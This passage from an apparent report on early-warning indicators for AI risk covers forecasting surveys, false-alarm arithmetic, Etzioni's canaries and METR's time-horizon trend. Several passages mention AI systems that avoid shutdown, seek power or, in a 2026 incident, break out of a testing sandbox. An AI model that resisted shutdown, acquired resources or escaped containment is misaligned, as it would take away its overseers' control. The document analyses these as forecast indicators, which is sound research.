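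The website questions were easy to beat, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, such as whether AI will make films, rather than questions that bear on extinction. The scores were also low. Among questions due by 2030, the one about people locked out of money or voting scored highest, at 3.55 per cent of the possible maximum, mostly because of one forecaster's answer. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The other seven answers average roughly half a per cent, which is still above the best website question, at 0.28 per cent.

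Eleven experts worried about AI also rated a selection of the questions. They put the risk of extinction at 16.8 per cent on average, compared with 0.25 per cent among the superforecasters. The table shows the share of uncertainty that each group expected some of the signs to remove.

| Sign | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or other basics by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
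| By 2030, specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the results don't support a ranking. Among the experts, however, the broader difference between earlier and later indicators was significant. Indicators due by 2030 would remove an average of 0.63 per cent of the experts' uncertainty, while those due between 2050 and 2070 would remove 5.9 per cent. As with bottlenecks on a causal map, the more informative indicators come later and leave less time to respond.

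The indicator in the last row of the table would move the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts in opposite directions. If there were no capable and aligned AI by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI to mean that there was probably no AI that advanced, aligned or not.

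### Signs that would bring two camps together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a project to look for signs that would bring people closer together rather than drive them apart. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The target event was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each summarised the other's views. The median time spent on this was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants.

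The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. One of the best at narrowing the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a yes would worry them. A no would reassure the concerned, because several years of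 progress would have passed without these abilities becoming apparent. For the median pair, one person from each camp, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

Other questions were much more informative to one camp than to the other. The concerned group wanted to know how research on aligning AI would turn out, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually sought power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities mattered surprisingly little to either group. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Forecasters can reasonably watch for this, but it is nearly useless as a public indicator because it shows that something has happened but not what.

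The two camps differed more about what would happen after 2030. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar odds (40 per cent among the concerned and 30 per cent among the sceptics) to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. An indicator due by 2030 can do only a little to settle that disagreement.

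People who disagree about the size of the risk from AI may not need to settle the disagreement before they can agree on action. One sceptic argued that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high". An indicator can still be useful when two people's estimates remain far apart, if it raises both above the level at which they would act.

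### Whether people move as they expected

A conditional forecast requires people to predict their own future opinions, and they may not do this well. Some of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* at first gave probabilities that contradicted one another, and the survey prompted them to revise. Seven of them later worked through every combination of four signs, and their average estimate of extinction was 0.94 per cent instead of 0.25. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events in the intervening months or the exercise itself had caused this.

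To check people's promises against their later behaviour, researchers have to go back to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is suited to this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the general public. In spring 2026 the project repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

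The same survey asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. It used METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly eight months of expected progress had happened within weeks. A longer time horizon may be weak evidence about AI's place in society, so the experts did not necessarily need to change their view of 2040 more than they did. A conditional forecast made in 2025 would have shown how much they thought such a result should change that view.

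The panel's next survey did ask for conditional forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure is 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If these were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 20 per cent chance, today's estimate would be 3.6 per cent, and learning which scenario had occurred would shift it by about 2.6 percentage points on average.

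This seems to conflict with the finding that many capabilities were weak cruxes, but the rapid scenario combines almost every capability, and a single benchmark result provides far less information. The rapid scenario would also be a late warning, because the experts attributed its higher risk to society having less time to adapt.

### Milestones without probabilities

Researchers can also ask people what would change their minds without asking for numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would considerably change the participant's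 view.

| Milestone | Times raised | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding ability | 8 | AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| Existence proofs | 5 | AI trains a model with very little human help |
| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need human researchers |
| Faster human researchers | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
| Secrecy | 2 | Companies keep their best models for their own research |

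Several of those who mentioned coding cited METR's time horizon. One researcher named the point at which people can no longer understand at all how a model works.

Field and colleagues' list is a good source of indicators to score, but the counts show only which signs came to mind, not how much each would change a forecast. Success in mathematics competitions was among the existence proofs, but AI had already won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, so this sign could no longer change a forecast. A doctoral student expected AI to find a much more efficient way to train models within a year or two, and would have been impressed if it did. By the arithmetic above, the student's forecast should have changed more if this didn't happen than if it did.

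### The price of precision

To score an indicator, forecasters need a question that two people will resolve the same way. One participant in Field and colleagues' study, a forecasting researcher, thought that making a threshold more concrete unavoidably moves it further from the abstract risk behind it.

The expert panel encountered this problem in June 2026. Its median expert had given a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, even though it revealed a good deal about whether governments would intervene.

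Loose wording can misrepresent a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, at first said the average expert gave a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23 per cent. The institute corrected the announcement and the report after critics explained the error.

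### Forecasts and causal maps

The great advantage of conditional forecasts over causal maps is that they can eventually be scored. If a forecaster gives a sign a 20 per cent chance of appearing by 2030, the outcome will be known in 2030, and a record of many such outcomes will show whose probabilities deserve trust. That record is still thin, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The link between the sign and the target event is much harder to check than the sign itself. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public set of questions on a forecasting website, pairs extinction by 2100 with four of the institute's best signs, and it closes in 2100. Until then, a high value of information means that a sign would change forecasters' minds,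 though that change could be a mistake.

The probabilities also show disagreements that a vote on a map would hide, such as the opposite reactions to a world without aligned AI, but only for the questions on the list. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and asking them all the same conditional questions can miss this. An open interview, or a map that each person draws alone, is more likely to reveal these differences.

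Causal maps are better at showing how an outcome would come about. McCaslin and colleagues did not require a sign to cause the outcome, or ask their interviewees whether it did. The superforecasters' second most informative sign for 2030 was revenue from deep learning doubling every two years, which would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2.5 on average. Revenue growth may be a good sign of how fast AI is spreading, but a government that held revenue down with a tax would have no reason to think it had reduced the risk by the same factor. To choose a response, officials need to ask how the probability would change if they acted. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters this about different investment, strategic and diplomatic choices. A causal map can suggest which actions to ask about.

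## How often indicators are right and how much time they give

A forecaster can misjudge how far a sign should move her estimate. The right amount depends on how often the sign comes before the target event and how often it appears without the event following. Weather services keep these counts for their warnings. The same method applies to AI, though there are far fewer events to count.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

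The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of periods in which the target event happens. The hit rate is the share of those events that the sign precedes. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free periods in which the sign appears.

Suppose officials watch for a kind of event that can recur, such as a serious cyberattack by AI agents, over 1,000 periods. The base rate is 5 per cent, the hit rate is 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

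| | Event follows | No event | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign appears | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No sign | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The sign appears 135 times and the event follows 40 times, so only about 30 per cent of the warnings are right. This is lower than most people would guess from a hit rate of 80 per cent. There are 19 quiet periods for every event, so even a small share of them produces a lot of false alarms. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

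share of warnings that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

If the event were rarer, with a base rate of 1 per cent, fewer than 8 per cent of the warnings would be right, even though the indicator was no worse.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the example, the sign raises the probability of the event from 5 to 30 per cent, and its absence lowers it to about 1.2 per cent.

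The US National Weather Service tracks the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. This is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, but in the example the rate is 10 per cent and the ratio is 70 per cent. For real tornado warnings, the ratio was 74 per cent over five years, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that the service warns of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. Even with radar and decades of practice, the service does slightly worse than the invented sign, so it would be unreasonable to expect an AI canary to be right most of the time.

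Nobody can count a base rate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as they can for tornadoes, because it can arrive for the first time only once. Any figure for it is therefore a judgement. A canary also needs a deadline for the target event, because if the event is only expected to follow "eventually", the canary's appearance can never count as a false alarm.

### When a warning justifies acting

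Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened. When the probability of the event is p, acting saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If a precaution costs £10 million and would avoid a loss of £100 million, officials should act whenever the probability of the event is above 10 per cent. In the example, they should act when the sign appears, since the probability is then 30 per cent, but not when it is absent, since the probability is then 1.2 per cent. Over the 1,000 periods, never acting would cost £5 billion in losses, and acting every time would cost £10 billion in precautions. Acting only on the warnings would cost £2.35 billion, made up of £1.35 billion in precautions and £1 billion in losses from the ten events that came without a sign. This is less than half the cost of never acting, even though 70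 per cent of the warnings are false alarms.

This indicator can only change the decisions of people for whom a precaution costs between 1.2 and 30 per cent of the loss. Below that range, they should take the precaution whether or not the sign appears, and above it, they should not take it even when the sign does appear. It therefore makes little sense to call an indicator good or bad without saying what somebody would do about it.

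### Usable lead time

The rule assumes that there is still time to act. What counts is the usable lead time:

usable lead time = total lead time − time to detect − time to agree − time to respond

Suppose someone uses AI to manipulate an election, and a warning sign appears 18 months before the vote. Researchers take three months to notice it, officials take six to agree that it matters, and a new rule takes a year to pass and enforce. The usable lead time is minus three months, so the warning comes too late even though it was right. If officials had agreed on their response beforehand, they would have avoided the six months of argument, and the rule would have been in force three months before the vote.

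Waiting for better evidence uses up this time, so acting can become less valuable even as officials grow more confident. If a loss of £100 million has a probability of 30 per cent today and acting now would avoid it, acting is worth £30 million before its cost. A year later the probability might be 60 per cent, but if acting by then would avoid only £40 million of the loss, it would be worth only £24 million. Cremer and Whittlestone's map did not include estimates of time, but they suggested that later versions should, so that people could pick canaries that leave room to prepare.

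### The case for more false alarms

Cremer and Whittlestone suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. They argued that spending slightly too much on monitoring canaries that turn out to be false is better than missing a chance to anticipate a large effect on society.

Accepting more false alarms can be worthwhile when responding to a warning costs little. Suppose officials loosen the definition of the sign in the example, so that it precedes 96 per cent of events but also appears in 30 per cent of quiet periods. It now precedes 48 of the 50 events instead of 40, and produces 285 false alarms instead of 95. Of the 198 extra warnings, only eight, or about 4 per cent, are right. Loosening the definition is therefore worthwhile only if acting on a warning costs less than about 4 per cent of the loss avoided when the warning is right.

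Monitoring easily meets that condition, because reading papers and running tests costs very little compared with a manipulated election or a sudden collapse in employment. A ban on a line of research might not. A government could sensibly use the loose definition to decide what to study and the strict one to decide what to restrict. Cremer and Whittlestone's argument is about monitoring, so it justifies only the first use.

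The calculation also treats each alarm as separate from the last. If people respond less after a false alarm, some of the harm from the next real event should count against the false alarm.

### Whether people stop responding

Tornado warnings are useful for studying whether false alarms affect what people do, because there are many warnings and most are false. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take shelter, look for information or protect their property. The correlation with sheltering was weak, at about −0.20. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of the effect, but urged caution about it.

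Nearly 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. After adjustment for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. If people were ignoring warnings because so many had been false, one would expect them to have noticed. They may have learned from experience without being able to report it, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

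Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it. But the ratio in the respondents' counties averaged about 88 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. Because so few counties had reliable warnings, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Lim and colleagues also cite a study by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and the length of the warnings.

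Together, these studies suggest that a small effect is more likely than none, but they don't support the fear that a few false alarms will make everyone stop listening. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) is a little more pessimistic about hazards with many false alarms. It describes warnings about these hazards as less effective over time at prompting people to act early, and recommends openness as a way to keep people's trust.

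Trainor and colleagues' interviews suggest why openness might help. The largest group of respondents understood a false alarm as a reasonable warning that had not come true. Another 35 per cent understood it as a warning without good cause, and some of them believed they had been lied to. The Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. Publishers of AI indicators could do better by stating in advance what they expect to happen and by when, then reporting whether it did.

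False alarms about AI could be more damaging than false tornado warnings. A resident who shelters unnecessarily loses only a few minutes, but a legislature that passes an expensive law because of an indicator, and then sees nothing happen, may be much less willing to listen to the next warning.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examines costly government responses. It is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of how authorities have handled hazards. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist.

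Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed four. These were the US government's swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn for fear of a crop disease that did not return. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, as with acid rain. In another third the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the others were alarms on which no regulator had acted, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop authorities from taking precautions.

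The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 88 cases are a collection of critics' complaints, not a sample of warnings, so four out of 88 isn't a false-alarm ratio. It isn't a false-alarm rate either, because nobody counted the quiet periods. The definition also shifts the burden of proof, because a case with uncertain evidence doesn't count as a false alarm even though it hasn't been shown to be a correct warning. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the analysis on similar grounds. He thought it counted many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Criteria like these could hide many false alarms.

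Hansen and Tickner left out alarms that regulators did not act on. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but it would be a mistake in a study of indicators, because such alarms can still change what the public does. In 1998, a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Hansen and Tickner did not count this scare because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

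The swine flu case is the most useful of the four for thinking about AI, because the officials' reasons for acting looked good at the time. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. A major epidemic had followed every known appearance of a new strain. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

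The decision was not obviously foolish under the rule for acting. Influenza had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968, so if vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, a 2 to 3.5 per cent chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify spending $135 million. The threshold would be higher after accounting for people whom the vaccine harmed or failed to protect. The estimate of the probability was weak, because "every new strain so far" meant only a handful of strains, and observers could easily have missed an outbreak that died out in a barracks.

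One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign. The head of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues reportedly rejected this because distribution would take too long. They had a precedent in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. Their argument about usable lead time was reasonable, but the committee never discussed it openly.

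### Etzioni's canaries

AI does have a list of canaries old enough to check. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published the article that inspired Cremer and Whittlestone in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He named four signs that human-level AI might be approaching:

- machines that formulate their own learning problems, which he compared to a person deciding to learn to drive and working out what to practise
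- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, across a wide range of unexpected situations
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with an assistant like Alexa on a rich topic

He left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that could pass it would already have human-level intelligence. He did not think any of the four canaries was close to dying. If one did die, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he considered worry about superintelligence a distraction from problems such as unemployment and discrimination.

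Etzioni used the canaries mainly to reassure, so his argument depends on their hit rate. The absence of a sign is reassuring only if the event rarely happens without it. In the earlier example, the absence of a sign lowers the probability from 5 to 1.2 per cent, but if the hit rate were 40 per cent instead of 80, the probability would fall only to 3.4 per cent. Etzioni gave no evidence that self-driving cars or AI doctors had to come before human-level AI.

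Etzioni's critics focused on how much time the canaries would give. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a point-by-point reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepted that several of the canaries would be good signs but argued that preparation might take many years and should begin before they appeared. It compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had started to spread. It also argued that early work could show which approaches to AI were likely to be safe while researchers could still choose between them. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should worry much sooner if the interval between the canaries and human-level AI might be short. He added that safety concerns could keep a capability out of use after it existed, in which case watching for its use would give a late warning.

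### Where the four stand in late 2026

The language canary, one of Etzioni's warning signs, has appeared. His example was a Winograd schema, a sentence in which the reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Alexa could not tell whether his trophy or his suitcase was too large. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* put the best AI score on a set of these puzzles at 71 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for people. Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 94.4 per cent, according to *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI. By then, millions of people were also having long conversations with chatbots on topics of their choice.

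Etzioni had seen an early version of this and discounted it. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, a conversation Stanford HAI published in October 2020, he compared the excitement over GPT-3 with that over the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic and led people to expect human-level intelligence soon. He thought GPT-3 did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He had good grounds for caution, since AI had produced false alarms for decades. But the same family of systems passed his own language test soon afterwards, so his caution made him slow to see a real advance.

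Self-driving cars are harder to judge. By August 2025, Waymo had about 2,000 cars in its American commercial fleet, carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. They work in particular areas of some cities, while a competent human driver can manage an unfamiliar road abroad. Etzioni asked for "human-level driving" without specifying which roads. This canary also depends on law as well as technology. In the Stanford HAI conversation, Etzioni shared his host's worry that juries might hold back cars because of single mistakes, even if the cars were far safer than people on average.

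AI doctors are at a similar stage. In 2025, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system interviewing actors by text had diagnosed the illnesses they were portraying more accurately than primary care doctors did. The system handled the interview and the diagnosis, two of the hardest things Etzioni asked for, but under controlled conditions. Nobody has set a test for the rest of his description, and "unexpected situations" are difficult to test because the test's designers have to anticipate them.

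Etzioni called machines that formulate their own learning problems the most interesting of his four "canaries", or warning signs. He told Stanford HAI that this meant choosing what to learn, labelling the data and defining the measure of error that training should reduce. AI agents can now do all of these when a researcher gives them a broad goal. If Etzioni meant that a machine must also set the goal itself, as the learner driver in his example does, this sign may not have appeared yet. Of the four signs, it is the one whose appearance would be easiest to dispute.

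One of Etzioni's four canary indicators has been met, and the other three have been partly or arguably met, depending on how one reads a sentence from 2020. It is also unclear whether he was right that they would give ample time before human-level AI. More than three years after the language indicator was met, he does not appear to think that human-level AI has arrived. In early 2026 he described AI agents as "power tools" and thought that reliability was still a long way off, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*.

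But that time was supposed to be for building safeguards. That summer, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes a debate in which Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark disagreed about whether the cause was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need. Etzioni was still having to argue for this basic precaution six years after his article, so his critics were right that people don't necessarily use the years they have.

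### The candidates of 2020 and 2021

Cremer and Whittlestone's candidate canaries for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were symbol-like representations, flexible memory and, in the 2021 paper only, positing unobservable entities. All three are abilities inside a system, so they are harder to observe than a driverless car.

Flexible memory comes closest to having a clear status. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to open the way to continual learning, in which a system goes on learning as new data arrive. Kinas (2026), a summary of eight January 2026 interviews with AI leaders and commentators, lists continual learning, long-term planning and robustness among the things that systems still lack. This fits the map if flexible memory has not arrived either. Yet many AI agents write notes to a file, find them again later and use them in a different task. On a plain reading of Cremer and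 Whittlestone's definition, these agents have flexible memory. If so, the indicator has been met but continual learning has not yet followed. But the definition also allows the view that real memory requires changes inside the network, in which case flexible memory has not arrived.

They also expected flexible memory to help systems learn how to learn. In 2020, GPT-3 could already do well on some language tests without further training for them, which many researchers regarded as a form of learning how to learn. Yet it kept no memory from one conversation to the next. The later milestone seems to have arrived before its supposed prerequisite, but only if GPT-3 was learning how to learn and lacked flexible memory.

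AI systems probably already have some ability to posit things they cannot observe, such as other people's intentions. Chatbots routinely answer questions about what a character in a story wants or wrongly believes. People dispute whether chatbots represent the character's mind or have absorbed how people write about minds, and more correct answers will not settle the dispute.

### Mathematics and the order of arrival

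Mathematical reasoning is easier to check than any of the other candidates. Cremer and Whittlestone defined it as the ability to develop, identify and search for mathematical proofs and to follow logical deduction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

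Cremer and Whittlestone's definition doesn't require a system to work unaided, so Claude can meet it even though Alpöge, by his own account, guided the approach until near the end. Etzioni called a Go program's victory over a human champion in 2016 a win for the programmers, and someone could say the same of this proof. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and it would be unreasonable to deny that Claude can develop proofs.

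On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, an arrow runs from symbol-like representations to mathematical reasoning, which depends on them. The proof can be reconciled with the map in three ways. These representations may already have formed inside large neural networks, in which case the map had the order right, but nobody recorded when the milestone was reached, so it gave no warning. Claude may instead reason without them, in which case the arrow is wrong. Or the arrow may be too weak a claim for the proof to test, since Cremer and Whittlestone wrote in 2020 that an arrow means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely, which no single proof can contradict.

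The proof does count against a simpler picture, in which AI acquires the basic abilities of a child before the advanced ones of a scholar. An AI system helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics in the same year that AI leaders were still listing continual learning, which every child can do, among the abilities AI lacked. Cremer and Whittlestone did not make mathematics depend on continual learning, so this isn't a reversal on their map. But it is a reason not to be reassured when an elementary ability is missing, unless there is evidence that the dangerous ability requires it.

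One proof is a single impressive case that people chose to examine afterwards. A fair test of the map would date the arrival of all 34 milestones and count how often the milestone at the tail of an arrow came before the one at its head. If the arrows were strict and the dates clear, this test could score the map long before HLMI arrived. Most of the milestones have no dates because nobody agreed beforehand what would count as arrival.

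For flexible memory, people could agree on a test in which testers teach a system 200 new facts, change 50 of them a week later, and after another month give it tasks that need the current versions, without repeating any of the facts. The indicator would be triggered when a system got 90 per cent of the tasks right. The test would leave out much of what specialists mean by memory, as they would rightly object, but it would produce a date, and people could then see whether the abilities that were supposed to follow did so.

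## What happens when a measurement becomes famous

When a test produces a clear number, people tend to repeat the number without describing the test. This happened to two measurements published in 2025. One is the time horizon from METR, the group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the other is an estimate of how far employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that AI might take over. Forecasters, journalists and officials have treated both as warnings, though nobody chose either as a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, by working back from a target event.

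### How METR turns tasks into hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that would outlast any single test. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Converting data between formats takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

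To get these times, METR had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task, and if a fourth gives up after six hours, that attempt doesn't count. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so the researchers estimated them.

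AI agents then tried each task about eight times. They succeeded less often on longer tasks, so METR fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each system's results. For a task of length t, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 log₂(h/t)))

where p is the chance of success and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, which is where the 50 per cent comes from. The 0.6 sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It is only an illustrative value, because METR estimates a separate slope for each system.

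*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task. The table compares the two curves for a system with a five-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant risk of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 87% |
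| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 14% | under 1% |

Two people can therefore agree that a system has a five-hour horizon and still disagree about whether it could ever finish a week's work. On the logistic curve, this system succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about an hour or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

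A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

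### A trend that sped up

In the 2025 paper, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that rate continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the earlier figures using a larger set of 228 tasks. The change of tasks made AI progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the one for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

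Even so, people who worked closely with the measurements underestimated what came next. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described a forecast she had made in January, before METR's estimates for the next models came out. She had expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

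METR's next big revision came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would bring it to about a working month by mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation. A government that had planned around the seven-month trend would have less time than it thought.

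The update also included tasks that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models were improving, and METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

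### Running out of hard tasks

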